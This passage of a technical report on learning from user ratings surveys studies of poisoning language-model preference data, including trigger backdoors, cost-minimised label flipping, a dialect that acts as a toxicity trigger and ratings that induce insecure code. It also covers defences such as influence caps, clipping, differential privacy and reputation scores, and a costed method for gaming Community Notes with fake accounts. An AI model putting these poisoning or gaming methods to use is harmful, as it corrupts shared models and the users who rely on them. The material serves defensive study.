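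Sanderson and colleagues chose the pairs to flip at random, but an attacker who can see the whole dataset could choose more carefully. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) shows that different sets of flipped labels can produce the same reward model, so an attacker can look for a set with fewer flips. The reduction is largest when the dataset has many more labels than the reward model has features (the numbers it uses to describe an answer). Many labels then carry overlapping information, so fewer flips can have the same effect.

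In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) found a way to identify the labels that most affect what a reward model learns about safety. Flipping a small number of those labels substantially lowered the model's safety score but hardly changed its score on ordinary chat. The number of poisoned labels an attack needs therefore depends heavily on which ones the attacker can change. These results describe a worst case, because an ordinary user cannot see the dataset or pick out its most influential labels.

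### When number matters and when share matters

Honest ratings protect a model mainly when they concern the same behaviour as the attack. Suppose 1,000 honest users compared the same two answers about a medicine and all chose the correct one. To make 90% of the comparisons favour the wrong answer, an attacker who can flip labels must change 900 of them. An ordinary user, who can only add ratings, would have to add 9,000. With 10,000 honest comparisons, both numbers are ten times as large, so success depends on the share of these comparisons that are poisoned.

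Suppose the company also collects a million ratings on poems, holiday plans and spreadsheets. These ratings have little direct effect on which answer the model gives about the medicine, though they can weaken the attack indirectly, for example by making the attacker's ratings rarer in each batch. The number of poisoned ratings therefore matters more here than their share of the whole dataset.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, make a related point mathematically for a simplified version of DPO. They prove that the attacker must flip at least

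‖g‖/(2β)

labels to reach a chosen target exactly. Here g is the combined pull of the honest data and the training penalty away from the target, and ‖g‖ is the strength of that pull. Each flip can change the pull by at most 2β, which is where the formula comes from. If honest ratings oppose the target, adding more of them increases g and the attacker has to flip more labels. Ratings on unrelated subjects may add almost nothing to g. A smaller β weakens the effect of each flipped label, but it also weakens the pull of each honest one, so it is not a reliable defence.

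In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) derive upper bounds on the number of poisoned pairs an attacker needs that grow with the size of the honest dataset. These bounds prove that this many pairs are enough, but fewer might also work. Yang and colleagues describe the result as showing that an attacker needs numerous poisoned pairs, which an upper bound can't prove.

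A lower bound would show the minimum number of pairs the attacker needs. The one that Nika and colleagues prove for DPO shrinks as the honest dataset grows, because some of the honest data might happen to push the model towards the attacker's target. For a large enough dataset, the bound falls below zero and rules nothing out. Their attacker also tries to bring the model's behaviour as a whole close to a chosen target. Souly and colleagues only planted one response to one trigger, which leaves nearly everything else unchanged, so it is not surprising that they needed so few documents.

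The experiments are easier to reconcile when the attacker, the goal and the test appear side by side:

| Experiment | Attacker | Goal | Poisoned data | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Data writer | Gibberish after a trigger | 250 documents, at any model size tested | Worked |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | Data writer | German after a trigger | 50 to 90 examples among up to 100,000 | Over 80% success |
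| Sanderson and colleagues, DPO | Label flipper | Harmful answers after a trigger | 2% of pairs | 100% on the smallest model |
| Sanderson and colleagues, reward model and PPO | Label flipper | Harmful answers after a trigger | 5% of pairs | No meaningful effect |
| Hilel and colleagues, forced choice | Ordinary user | Belief in an invented animal | 200 of 2,000 ratings | Chosen 51% or 65% of the time |
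| Hilel and colleagues, open-ended facts | Ordinary user | Invented facts and fake news | Up to 2,000 of 5,000 ratings | Did not carry over |
| Hilel and colleagues, open-ended code | Ordinary user | Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 ratings | 60% of answers |

People who write the training data need the fewest examples to poison a model, especially when they use a trigger. Ordinary users have been much less successful at planting facts, but the insecure code results show that they can still do harm.

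For a company, the total number of ratings is therefore a poor measure of safety. An assistant might have 3 million ratings but only 40 on a rare disease. If someone added 300 dishonest ratings on that disease, the dishonest ratings would outnumber the honest ones by more than seven to one. None of these experiments tested that situation directly. A useful next experiment would keep the number of poisoned ratings fixed and compare the effect of adding honest ratings on the same subject with the effect of adding the same number on unrelated subjects.

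### How narrow examples can have broad effects

An attack can also affect prompts that look quite different from the poisoned examples. Abbas and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on ordinary instructions, mixed with a small number of prompts in African American Vernacular English. Each of these prompts came with a toxic answer based on one of ten racial stereotypes.

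Poisoning 1% of the examples, about 40 of 4,000, markedly increased the toxicity of the smaller model's answers to prompts in that dialect. Toxicity changed comparatively little when the same prompts were in Standard American English. The effect was stronger in the larger model.

A likely explanation is that the dialect was the easiest feature for training to link to the toxic answers. The poisoned prompts differed in subject and stereotype but were all written in the same dialect, so adjusting the weights that respond to it would make toxic answers more likely across all the examples. The same adjustment would also affect new prompts in that dialect, whatever their subject. The dialect then works much like a backdoor trigger, except that many people use it every day without knowing it has this effect.

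This study shows why checking only the subject of the poisoned examples can miss the damage. A company that found the 40 examples might retest the model on the ten stereotypes in standard English and find little wrong, while people who write in the dialect kept getting toxic answers to unrelated questions. The attacker in this study wrote examples rather than ratings, and an automatic classifier measured the toxicity, so the result does not show how many dishonest ratings would have the same effect.

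## Limiting how much one user can change

In the poisoning experiments, honest ratings on unrelated subjects did little to protect a model. A company that wants to stop one person from changing everyone's answers therefore needs an influence cap, which limits how much one user's feedback can change a shared model, no matter what that user sends.

Suppose a training method A turns a set of ratings D into a result A(D), which could be an approval estimate, a reward or a full set of weights. The method has an influence cap of c if

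‖A(D) − A(D′)‖ ≤ c

for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ only in whether one user's ratings are included. The bars stand for distance, such as percentage points of estimated approval. The limit has to hold for every pair, including those in which the user sends the most damaging ratings possible.

Shrinkage does not limit one user's influence, because it treats 900 ratings from one person like 900 from different people. Capping each user's influence still leaves the problem of small samples. If only three people have rated a habit and each gets equal weight, each controls a third of the average.

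A company can limit each user's influence by averaging each user's ratings first, then shrinking the average of those averages toward the prior, with k counting users rather than ratings. With a prior of 80% and k = 100, one person who sends 900 thumbs-down lowers the estimate to 79.2%, rather than the 8% that would result if k counted ratings, and no single user can move it by more than about one percentage point.

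### One total weight per user

The simplest cap gives every user the same total weight, however many ratings they send. Suppose 50 of 10,000 users send 200 ratings each, while the rest send two each. Those 50 supply 33% of the ratings (10,000 of 29,900), but the cap limits them to 0.5% of the total weight.

Limiting each user's influence can improve accuracy even if everyone is honest. If two ratings from the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the plain average of all 29,900 ratings is only as precise as an average of about 1,400 independent ratings, because the 50 heavy raters dominate it. Giving each user equal weight raises that number to about 15,400. If the correlation were zero, equal weights would waste about a third of the data.

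In training, the company can apply the cap by dividing the weight of each rating by the number of ratings its author gave. This limits each user's total weight but doesn't limit their effect on the model, because some examples change the model's parameters much more than others, and no other ratings offset an example on a topic that nobody else rates.

### Medians and trimmed means

Extreme values also shift an average. Suppose five users want the assistant to use cups in 0%, 10%, 20%, 60% and 100% of recipes. The mean is 38%, the median, or middle value, is 20%, and a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values is 30%.

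If the user who wants 60% demands 100%, the mean rises to 46% and the trimmed mean to 43%, but the median stays at 20%. Fake accounts are harder to resist. Two fake accounts demanding 100% would raise the median from 20% to 60%. However, fake accounts could not push the median outside the range of what honest users want until they outnumbered those users.

Medians are poorly suited to thumbs-up/thumbs-down ratings because the median is the majority's choice, whether approval is 51% or 99%. On bell-shaped data, a median works reasonably well but needs about 57% more users than a mean to be equally precise. It also gives unusual users almost no influence, whether or not they are honest.

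### Clipping each user's pull on the model

Clipping puts a limit inside the training process. At each step, the company does the following:

1. For each user in the batch, it calculates the average gradient, which is the change to the model's weights that the user's ratings call for.
2. If that gradient is longer than a chosen limit C, it scales the gradient down to length C.
3. It averages the gradients of all users in the batch and updates the model.

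With 1,000 users in a batch, one user can contribute at most C/1,000 to the average, whether that user sent two ratings or 200. PPO's clipping instead limits how much token probabilities can change, regardless of which users caused the change.

Setting C too low also reduces the influence of honest users who have good reasons to want a large change. Even a low C does not strictly cap a user's effect on the finished model, because a small update early in training alters every later gradient, and a small change in the weights can change behaviour a lot.

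### Adding noise for a formal guarantee

Differential privacy adds random noise during training to hide whether any particular person took part. At the user level, the requirement is

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

M is the training method, and D and D′ are datasets that differ only in one user's data. O is any set of possible outcomes, such as all the models that recommend a certain brand. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee, and δ is a small allowance for failure, which is zero in pure differential privacy.

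The same guarantee limits sabotage, because a person who can hardly change the probability of any outcome can't make a bad one much more likely. Suppose that without colluding users, training has a 1% chance of producing a model that recommends the brand. Under pure differential privacy with ε = 0.1 per user, ten colluding users can multiply that chance by at most e^1, raising it to 2.7%. For 100 colluders the factor is e^10, or about 22,000, which puts the bound far above 100% and provides no useful guarantee.

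The guarantee also weakens with every release. Someone whose ratings go into ten updates, each with ε = 0.1, has a total ε of 1. At Cursor's fastest pace of one release every five hours, ten updates would take about two days.

Google uses this approach in its phone keyboard, Gboard. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes small language models, with a few million parameters, that suggest the next word or choose among possible words. Each phone trains the model on its owner's typing, clips the resulting change and sends it to Google. A server adds up the changes from at least 6,500 phones, adds noise with a standard deviation seven times the clipping limit, and updates the shared model. A timer makes phones wait two to six days before taking part again, and no phone could take part more than eight times in any of the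 reported training runs.

Larger groups allow more noise with little loss of accuracy. Google found that 6,500 phones with a noise setting of 7 gave about the same accuracy as 500 phones with a setting of 0.54. The average had the same amount of noise in both cases, but relative to one phone's contribution, the noise was 13 times as large in the larger group.

In live tests in US English, Brazilian Portuguese and Indian English, people picked suggestions at a rate between 0.39% lower and 0.19% higher than with earlier models trained without differential privacy. Differential privacy therefore did little harm to the suggestions' usefulness, but its guarantees only loosely limit one device's influence. For seven of the models, ε ranged from 5.1 to 9.6, which would allow one device to multiply the probability of an outcome by up to about 170 at the lowest ε and 14,000 at the highest. Clipping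 and the timer probably provide more practical protection than the formal bound.

A privacy guarantee does not necessarily provide security. Xu and colleagues guarantee privacy for "well-behaved" devices, but in their published algorithm each phone clips its own change, so someone who modified the software on a phone might send a larger one. A company that stores ratings on its own servers can avoid this problem by clipping the changes itself.

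Thumbs data is less favourable than typing data because far fewer people provide it. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) evaluated two ways to protect users who contribute many records. One strengthens the protection for single records until it covers everything a user sent, and the other clips and adds noise at the user level. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared a new method with both on models of 2 and 7 billion parameters.

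One of their tests had 1,800 users, each with 50 judgements of summaries. At ε = 3, GPT-4 preferred the 2-billion-parameter model's summaries to those it wrote before RLHF only 39% of the time, so learning from the feedback had made the model worse. At ε = 8 the figure rose to 63%, so the feedback had helped. But e^8 is about 3,000, so that setting gave almost no formal protection against manipulation.

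Flipping ratings at random, a simpler method, would be nearly useless here because at ε = 3 with 50 ratings per user, each rating would keep its true value only 51.5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues add less noise by first removing outliers. At each step, their method drops any user whose gradient isn't close to those of at least half the other users. That would stop some attackers, but it could also exclude an honest minority from every step.

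Their guarantee covers only the ratings and treats the prompts and answers as public. It would therefore limit the influence of someone who flips ratings, but not the full influence of an ordinary user who also writes the prompts, as in the experiments by Hilel and colleagues.

### Reputation and troll detection

Another approach is to learn which users to trust. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* tried this in the experiment where trolls had raised the error rate to 31%. The model was a small classifier that recognises unsafe messages. The team split the data into parts, trained a model on all but one part, and compared its predictions with the labels in the remaining part. The team suspected a user of trolling if their labels disagreed with the predictions too often.

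Removing individual suspicious labels lowered the error rate from 31% to 19%. Removing suspicious users entirely lowered it only to 23%, because the trolls also gave some correct labels. Doing both lowered it to 12%, close to the 8% that perfectly removing the trolls' bad labels would have achieved.

The same combination raised the error rate from 21% to 28% when trolls wrote only subtle toxic messages and labelled them all safe. With no trolls, it raised the error rate from 4% to 5% by discarding honest labels. This kind of filter learns what is normal from the ratings it is checking, so it is likely to penalise honest people with unusual views and to accept ratings from attackers who dominate a topic.

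Newer methods give each rater a quality score instead of making a yes-or-no decision. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) tested this by replacing the ratings of between 1,000 and 100,000 of 172,780 active raters with partisan, random or always-positive ones. When an honest rater was compared with a corrupted one, the honest rater had the higher score 95% to 98% of the time. However, the corrupted raters did not coordinate, and every rater had at least 50 earlier ratings. The result may not hold for new accounts, which have no such history, or for hijacked accounts, which may have an excellent one.

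Attackers can also build a reputation on purpose. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) points out that existing methods of adjusting raters' weights largely assume that people report honestly. Companies also can't easily use contracts or test questions when users are anonymous. *Users as Annotators* (2025) suggests using differences in performance between models to decide how much to weight a user's comparisons.

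### Requiring agreement across groups

A company can also refuse to count popularity unless it comes from people who usually disagree. The social network X does this in Community Notes, where volunteers write short notes on misleading posts and other volunteers rate them. The algorithm predicts user u's rating of note n as

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generously the user rates, and i_n is how helpful the note is to people in general. The numbers f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which usually corresponds to political orientation. If a note appeals to only one side, f_u × f_n accounts for most of its support and i_n stays low. X normally requires i_n to reach 0.40 before it shows the note to everyone.

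The algorithm penalises large values, and *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the penalties as 0.15 for i_n and 0.03 for the viewpoint numbers. Explaining ratings by viewpoint, when it fits, therefore incurs a smaller penalty. Suppose a note has an average number of ratings, all "helpful", and every rater has a viewpoint of 0.5. With typical values for the other terms, i_n is 0.28, and more raters like these could never raise it above 0.29. If half the raters are instead at 0.5 and half at −0.5, i_n is 0.57 and X can show the note.

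For recipes, this rule would probably reject a switch to cup measurements if it pleased Americans but annoyed Europeans. It might accept a change that both groups liked, such as listing the ingredients first.

Attackers can fake agreement between users with different viewpoints. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), researchers at Stanford and X, simulated accounts that each rated 100 existing notes to acquire a chosen viewpoint. Accounts with different viewpoints could then support the same note. Among notes with below-median scores and at least ten ratings, fewer than ten added ratings per note could push up to 10.7% over the threshold. The team put the cost at $30.50 per note, almost all of it for ten phone numbers at $3 a month. This excludes the 1,000 earlier ratings, which would add $50 at the team's rate of five cents each unless the attacker automated them.

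These figures describe the core algorithm without X's other defences. X looks for accounts that often rate the same notes, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side. Selvam and colleagues also helped X add a check that recalculates each score using only ratings X requested. If the two scores differ too much, X does not show the note. If X asked a random 1% of users, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts.

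Attackers may find it easier to suppress notes than to promote them. In simulations reported in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), a coordinated group of about 20% of raters blocked every helpful note with a particular slant without affecting other notes. Even without an attack, the rule is slow to reach decisions. In the data that Selvam and colleagues used, 88% of notes were still waiting for more ratings.

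*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed training language models on this feedback, using a reward model that predicts how different types of users would rate a note. X now runs a model of roughly this kind, though its training method may differ. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Grok with extra training on Community Notes data. It is part of a system that wrote 52% of the notes X showed as helpful in June 2026, while using 22% of the ratings.

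People still decide which notes appear, so a badly trained writer would mostly waste their time. The result does not show how much the extra training alone helped, because the system also includes a second Grok model and several filters. Miller and colleagues also did not test whether faked agreement could corrupt the writer through its training data.

### Removing the reason to exaggerate

Users can manipulate a model without fake accounts if they can gain by exaggerating their preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that people who rate AI answers start rating strategically once they understand how a company combines the ratings. A method of combining ratings is strategyproof if nobody can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences.

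*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows with a small example that existing methods can let a person gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose answer A is worth 0.5 to Ann and 0.5 to Ben, while answer B is worth 0.75 to Ann and nothing to Ben. A method that maximises the total chooses A. If Ann claims that A is worth nothing to her, the totals become 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, so the method chooses B and Ann gains. In the worst case, one person who misreports can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

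However, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k people, any strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best possible model. Their proof uses a classic voting theorem, under which the only strategyproof rules are those that always follow one fixed person or always choose between the same two options.

One method allows a small incentive to lie in exchange for better results. It estimates each person's reward separately, takes the median for each feature of an answer, and chooses cautiously given the uncertainty. The possible gain from lying shrinks as each person provides more comparisons. But part of the error bound grows like k/√n, where k is the number of users and n is the number of comparisons per person. If the number of users doubles, each must provide four times as many comparisons to keep that part constant. With a million users who provide two comparisons each, the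 bound is too large to be useful.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies two other strategyproof rules. Under one, people vote separately on each pair of answers. The vote ignores how strongly people feel, so they gain nothing by exaggerating, but a 51% majority with a slight preference beats a 49% minority that cares a great deal.

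The other rule follows the preferences of one randomly chosen user, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can reproduce its average result. If 70% of users wanted cups, the model would use cups 70% of the time. The rule also strictly caps each user's influence. With 10,000 users, each controls 0.01% of the outcome and 100 colluders control 1%. But the company needs to know what each user would prefer on every question, and it can't learn that from a few thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

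Both studies are theoretical and assume that a fixed list of features determines what people like. Wojtowicz and colleagues illustrate their rules with real human preferences, including choices between language-model answers.

### What an attacker pays

| Method | One person with many accounts | Honest but unusual user | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weight per user | Every account gets a full share | Counts like anyone else | Calculation only |
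| Median | Can move it within the honest range; controls it with a majority | Has almost no say | Theory |
| Clipping and noise | Each account adds to the possible effect | May lose influence to clipping or outlier removal | Deployed in Gboard; tested on models with 2 and 7 billion parameters |
| Reputation | New or hijacked accounts may look honest | May look like a troll | Tested on a small classifier, BlenderBot conversations and Community Notes data |
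| Cross-group agreement | Can imitate different viewpoints | Needs support from other groups | Deployed on X; one language model trained on its data |
| Strategyproof rules | Do not stop fake accounts | Depends on the rule | Theory and human preference data |

Every method is weaker against someone who can open accounts cheaply, so the price of an account matters as much as the formula. In the example with 10,000 raters, an attacker under equal weighting would need about 5,000 accounts to get the 33% share that 50 heavy raters had without a cap. At $3 each, those accounts would cost $15,000 a month. On a topic with only 100 honest raters, 50 accounts would give the same share for $150.

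A company should check each user's share of the ratings on a topic as well as across the whole product. Asking randomly chosen users for ratings, as X does, makes fake accounts less useful, but it works poorly on small topics because a 1% sample of 100 raters contains only one person. For those topics, the company would have to ask nearly all the raters, or pay people who know the subject to check the answers.

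## When a few users should count for a lot

Shrinkage and influence caps both keep a few users from changing a shared model very much. The argument for holding those users back goes roughly like this:

1. A few ratings are weak evidence.
2. The current model already reflects far more evidence, from its training text, paid annotators and earlier users.
3. A wrong change to a shared model harms many people.
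4. Therefore, a few users should change the model only a little.

This works well for choices like giving recipes in grams, where people are reporting their tastes and a mistake does little harm. It works less well for dangerous errors, small groups, and reports that the company can check.

### A pharmacist reports a dangerous dose

Suppose a pharmacist reports that the assistant recommends ten times the safe dose of a children's medicine. The argument above covers only the harm from a wrong change, but if the pharmacist is right, leaving the model alone also harms people.

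Let p be the probability that the report is right, C the cost of acting on it, and L the loss that acting would avoid. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L, while acting costs C whether or not the report is right. The company should therefore act when

p > C/L

If temporarily blocking answers about this medicine would do 2 units of harm and the error would do 100, the company should block the answers when there is more than a 2% chance that the pharmacist is right. Even if the company is 97% sure that the pharmacist is mistaken, the remaining 3% is enough to justify blocking them.

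An expert's report can easily pass that threshold. Suppose the assistant gets one dose in 1,000 wrong, and pharmacists report half of the wrong doses they see and one in 500 of the correct ones. About 20% of their reports would be right. If ordinary users press thumbs-down on 5% of answers with wrong doses and 2% of answers with correct ones, only 0.25% of those thumbs-down are for a wrong dose. The pharmacist's report deserves more weight because pharmacists seldom complain about correct doses.

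A developer can act on a user's report without training the model on it. Drug regulators make a similar distinction. A report from a patient or doctor starts the process, and regulators then assess separately whether the drug caused the reaction, as *Pharmacovigilance workflow in Europe and Italy and pharmacovigilance terminology* explains. *Signals of adverse drug reactions communicated by pharmacovigilance stakeholders* quotes a definition under which information from a single source can be a safety signal if it is likely enough to justify checking and, when necessary, remedial action. According to *The completeness of adverse drug reaction reports in South Africa*, reports from patients and doctors were the basis for 57% of new regulatory actions by the US Food and Drug Administration in 2009, and for 76% of new boxed warnings, the most prominent kind on a drug's label. These figures don't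 show how many reports each decision took or how many other reports were false alarms.

An AI company could respond to the pharmacist in a similar way:

- Block the assistant's answers about the medicine, or add a warning to them.
- Have a second pharmacist check the dose against a standard reference.
- Add the question to the tests that every new version must pass.
- If the dose is wrong, write training examples based on the reference.

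Training on the report automatically would skip the check, and it might not fix the problem. One example among a million might not change the dose the model gives if the example has an ordinary weight, and giving it a very large weight could teach the model to refuse every question about medicines.

People can fake urgent reports, for example to get answers about a competitor's product blocked. If nine in ten reports from supposed pharmacists were fake, the share that were right would fall from 20% to the 2% threshold. A check that takes little effort helps here. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) analyses the same problem for doctors, who can withhold treatment, order a test, or treat without testing, and derives two probability thresholds that separate these options.

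Suppose a quick, reliable check adds a loss of 0.5. Checking first and blocking only if the report is right gives an average loss of 0.5 + 2p. This is better than doing nothing if p is above about 0.5%, and better than blocking immediately if p is below 75%. The company should therefore check most plausible reports before blocking anything, unless people could be hurt while the check is under way. Checking first also reduces the loss from a fake report from 2 to 0.5, because nothing gets blocked.

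### Groups too small to send many ratings

Suppose 500 of the assistant's million users write to it in Northern Sámi, a language of northern Scandinavia, and 40 of them complain that it confuses common words. Those 40 are 0.004% of all users but 8% of the group, which is too small to ever send many more complaints. The existing model is also a weak prior here, because its training text probably contained very little Northern Sámi. Blind users who find tables hard to follow with a screen reader have a similar problem. The needs of either group look like noise in an average over all users.

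Standard RLHF ignores how strongly people prefer one answer to another. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that a reward model trained on different people's comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average probability that someone prefers it to another answer.

Their example is a college admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. If 80% of students lose 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grants and the other 20% gain 50, mentioning them adds 9.2 units per student on average. But 80% of the comparisons favor leaving them out, so RLHF trains the chatbot to do that.

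Collecting more of the same comparisons doesn't solve this. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that if each person makes only one comparison, a population that doesn't care looks the same as one evenly split between strong opposing views. Under some assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell these populations apart, provided the company knows which comparisons came from the same person.

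Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, measured how badly a single reward model can serve a minority. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences, and varied the groups' relative sizes:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
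| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. At 10:1, the reward model therefore tended to favour the answers that the minority liked less.

### Methods for protecting small groups

The solution Chakraborty and colleagues propose, MaxMin-RLHF, starts by training several reward models. It assigns each user to the one that best predicts that user's choices, retrains each model on its own users, and repeats until the groups settle. It then trains the language model to maximise

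min_u E[r_u(x,y)] − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the group u that is currently worst off, and the second is the usual KL penalty. A group's size doesn't appear in the formula.

In three tests, simulated minority users preferred the MaxMin model's answers to the original model's in 56% to 60% of comparisons. When a single reward model trained on a 10:1 mixture of the two groups was used instead, the rate was 45% to 46%. But the MaxMin reward models appear to have been trained on equal numbers of users from both groups. Compared with a single reward model also trained on equal numbers, MaxMin's advantage for the minority was only 2 to 8 percentage points, and each test used just 50 prompts.

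MaxMin-RLHF also seems to work poorly when the group it is meant to protect is small. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated one of the original experiments, in which the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones. The minority had to supply about 20% of the data before it did roughly as well as the majority, whereas the Northern Sámi speakers make up only 0.05% of users.

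A separate reward model for a small group has very little data to learn from. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore use everyone's ratings to learn which traits of an answer matter to people, and the group's own ratings only to learn how much each trait matters to that group. This method loosely resembles shrinkage, and it raised win rates by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF. It would help less with a need that no other group shares.

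Siththaranjan and colleagues instead have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer rather than a single score. A wide range suggests that people disagree, or that something missing from the data affects their ratings. They tested this on a dataset where half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about avoiding harm, without labels showing which were which. They then scored each answer by the bottom of its range. With this scoring, the reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on 13% of prompts written to trick chatbots, compared with 25% for a standard reward model. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was only 2 percentage points lower.

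Scoring answers this way could protect people for whom an answer is much worse than average. But the two kinds of comparison were equally common in this test, and a group that supplied 0.05% of the ratings might barely widen the range. The researchers also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should borrow from social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions. In their example, 23 voters rank three options, and three well-known voting rules each pick a different winner. A company that combines conflicting ratings is therefore choosing a voting rule, whether or not it realises this. They also suggest selecting representative panels, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do. A company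 would probably learn more from a panel of 30 Northern Sámi speakers than from years of waiting for thumbs-down ratings.

One possible rule gives each group influence in proportion to its size. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that approximates this rule and limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. The method addresses the problem of a 51% majority getting its way every time, but it does little for very small groups. If 1% of users are blind and need answers without tables, and the model randomly leaves tables out 1% of the time, those users will still get a table 99% of the time.

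It helps more if the model knows when it is answering someone from the group. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed a method that gives different answers to different groups. The groups can overlap, but the company must define them in advance. They tested the method with real people's ratings of four coffees. Under a standard method that served everyone the same mix of coffees, the worst-served group could have been 28% more satisfied with the best single mix for that group. With the new method, the figure was 8%. The method's guarantees weaken as a group gets smaller, because they depend on how many ratings the group provides.

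For Northern Sámi speakers, the language of the prompt identifies the group, so the company could improve those answers while trying to keep other answers unchanged. Blind users would have to tell the assistant what they need, so they are better candidates for personal updates. These methods are still mostly confined to research. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that developers had not yet applied social-choice or similar methods to widely available models.

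### When groups exaggerate

Special protection for small groups gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the value to the worst-off group, is not strategyproof. Suppose 990 users value answer X at 0.5 and answer Y at 0.2, while ten users value X at 0.6 and Y at 0.9. With honest ratings, the 990 are worse off under either answer, so the model gives X. If the ten exaggerate their dissatisfaction by claiming that X is worth 0 to them and Y only 0.2, they appear to be the worst-off group, and the model always gives Y, even though the other 990 users prefer X.

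Requiring agreement across groups, as X does for Community Notes, would stop a few users from getting a change by faking a need for it. It could also block a change that only Northern Sámi speakers need, because nobody else has a reason to support it. A company could instead look for evidence of need that is hard to fake, such as feedback from a panel of people whose language skills it has tested, or results from a trial in which blind users try to complete a task.

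A group's demands also aren't justified just because the group is small. *Position* (2026) argues that developers should put a non-negotiable minimum standard first, even though this rules out many preferences people really have. Under such a standard, 500 users who wanted the assistant to insult their neighbours would have no claim to a model that did so.

### Reports that the company can check

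Suppose one user reports that a program the assistant wrote crashes when it receives an empty list. An engineer can check by running the program with an empty list. If it crashes, the user is right, even if 1,000 people who never tried an empty list gave the program a thumbs up. Similarly, if a user reports that the assistant cited a nonexistent paper, anyone can look for the paper in the journal where it supposedly appeared.

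A few ratings are weak evidence about what a million people like, because people differ. But one report can be enough to show that a program crashes on a given input, because whether it crashes doesn't depend on how many people complain. Some medical reports are nearly as conclusive. According to *Case Reports as Evidence in Pharmacovigilance* (2014), a single anecdote can sometimes prove that a drug caused a reaction.

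Once the company has confirmed a fault that a user reported, it can measure how common it is without waiting for more complaints. Engineers could ask the assistant for 200 similar programs and run each one with an empty list. If 30 of them crash, the fault rate is about 15%, with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The engineers can then train the assistant on similar prompts, rewarding programs that handle an empty list correctly.

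However, the checks can be wrong. Suppose 5% of reports are correct, and an automatic check confirms 95% of the correct reports and 2% of the false ones. About 71% of confirmed reports are then correct. If the check confirms 10% of the false reports, that falls to 33%. Running the same check again may repeat the mistake, so the company should use a different check before making a large change. It also has to protect whatever the check relies on. If the check looks up facts on a website anyone can edit, an attacker can change the website first and then file the report.

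A check may also test something narrower than the user's complaint. Finding a cited paper shows that it exists, but the paper may still contradict what the assistant said about it. If several users keep reporting a citation that has passed the automatic check, somebody should read the paper.

### When the number of reports is a poor guide

A small number of reports can deserve a lot of weight under any of these conditions:

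- Ignoring a correct report would cost much more than responding temporarily to a false one.
- Few users are in a position to notice the problem, because they belong to a small group or have rare knowledge.
- The current model learned from little relevant data, so it is a weak prior.
- The company can check the report directly.

The request for cups meets none of these conditions, so the original argument still applies to it. When one of them holds, the company should investigate sooner and use what it finds to decide how far to train the model. It should also compare the number of complaints with the number of people who could have noticed the problem. Complaints from three of the four pharmacists who asked about a medicine are more worrying than complaints from 300 of a million cooks.

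## When ratings reward the wrong behaviour

A company that only counts complaints can overlook a few users who are right. It can also make mistakes by trusting millions of ratings if most of them are wrong in the same way.

### Random and systematic error

Random error varies from one rating to the next, while systematic error pushes many ratings the same way. If each rating has variance v and all of them share a bias of b, the average of n independent ratings has an expected squared error of

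v/n + b²

More ratings shrink the sampling variance, v/n, but not the squared bias. If 80% of the n ratings are thumbs up, v is 0.16. With a bias of 10 percentage points, the two terms are equal at only 16 ratings, and beyond that the squared bias is larger.

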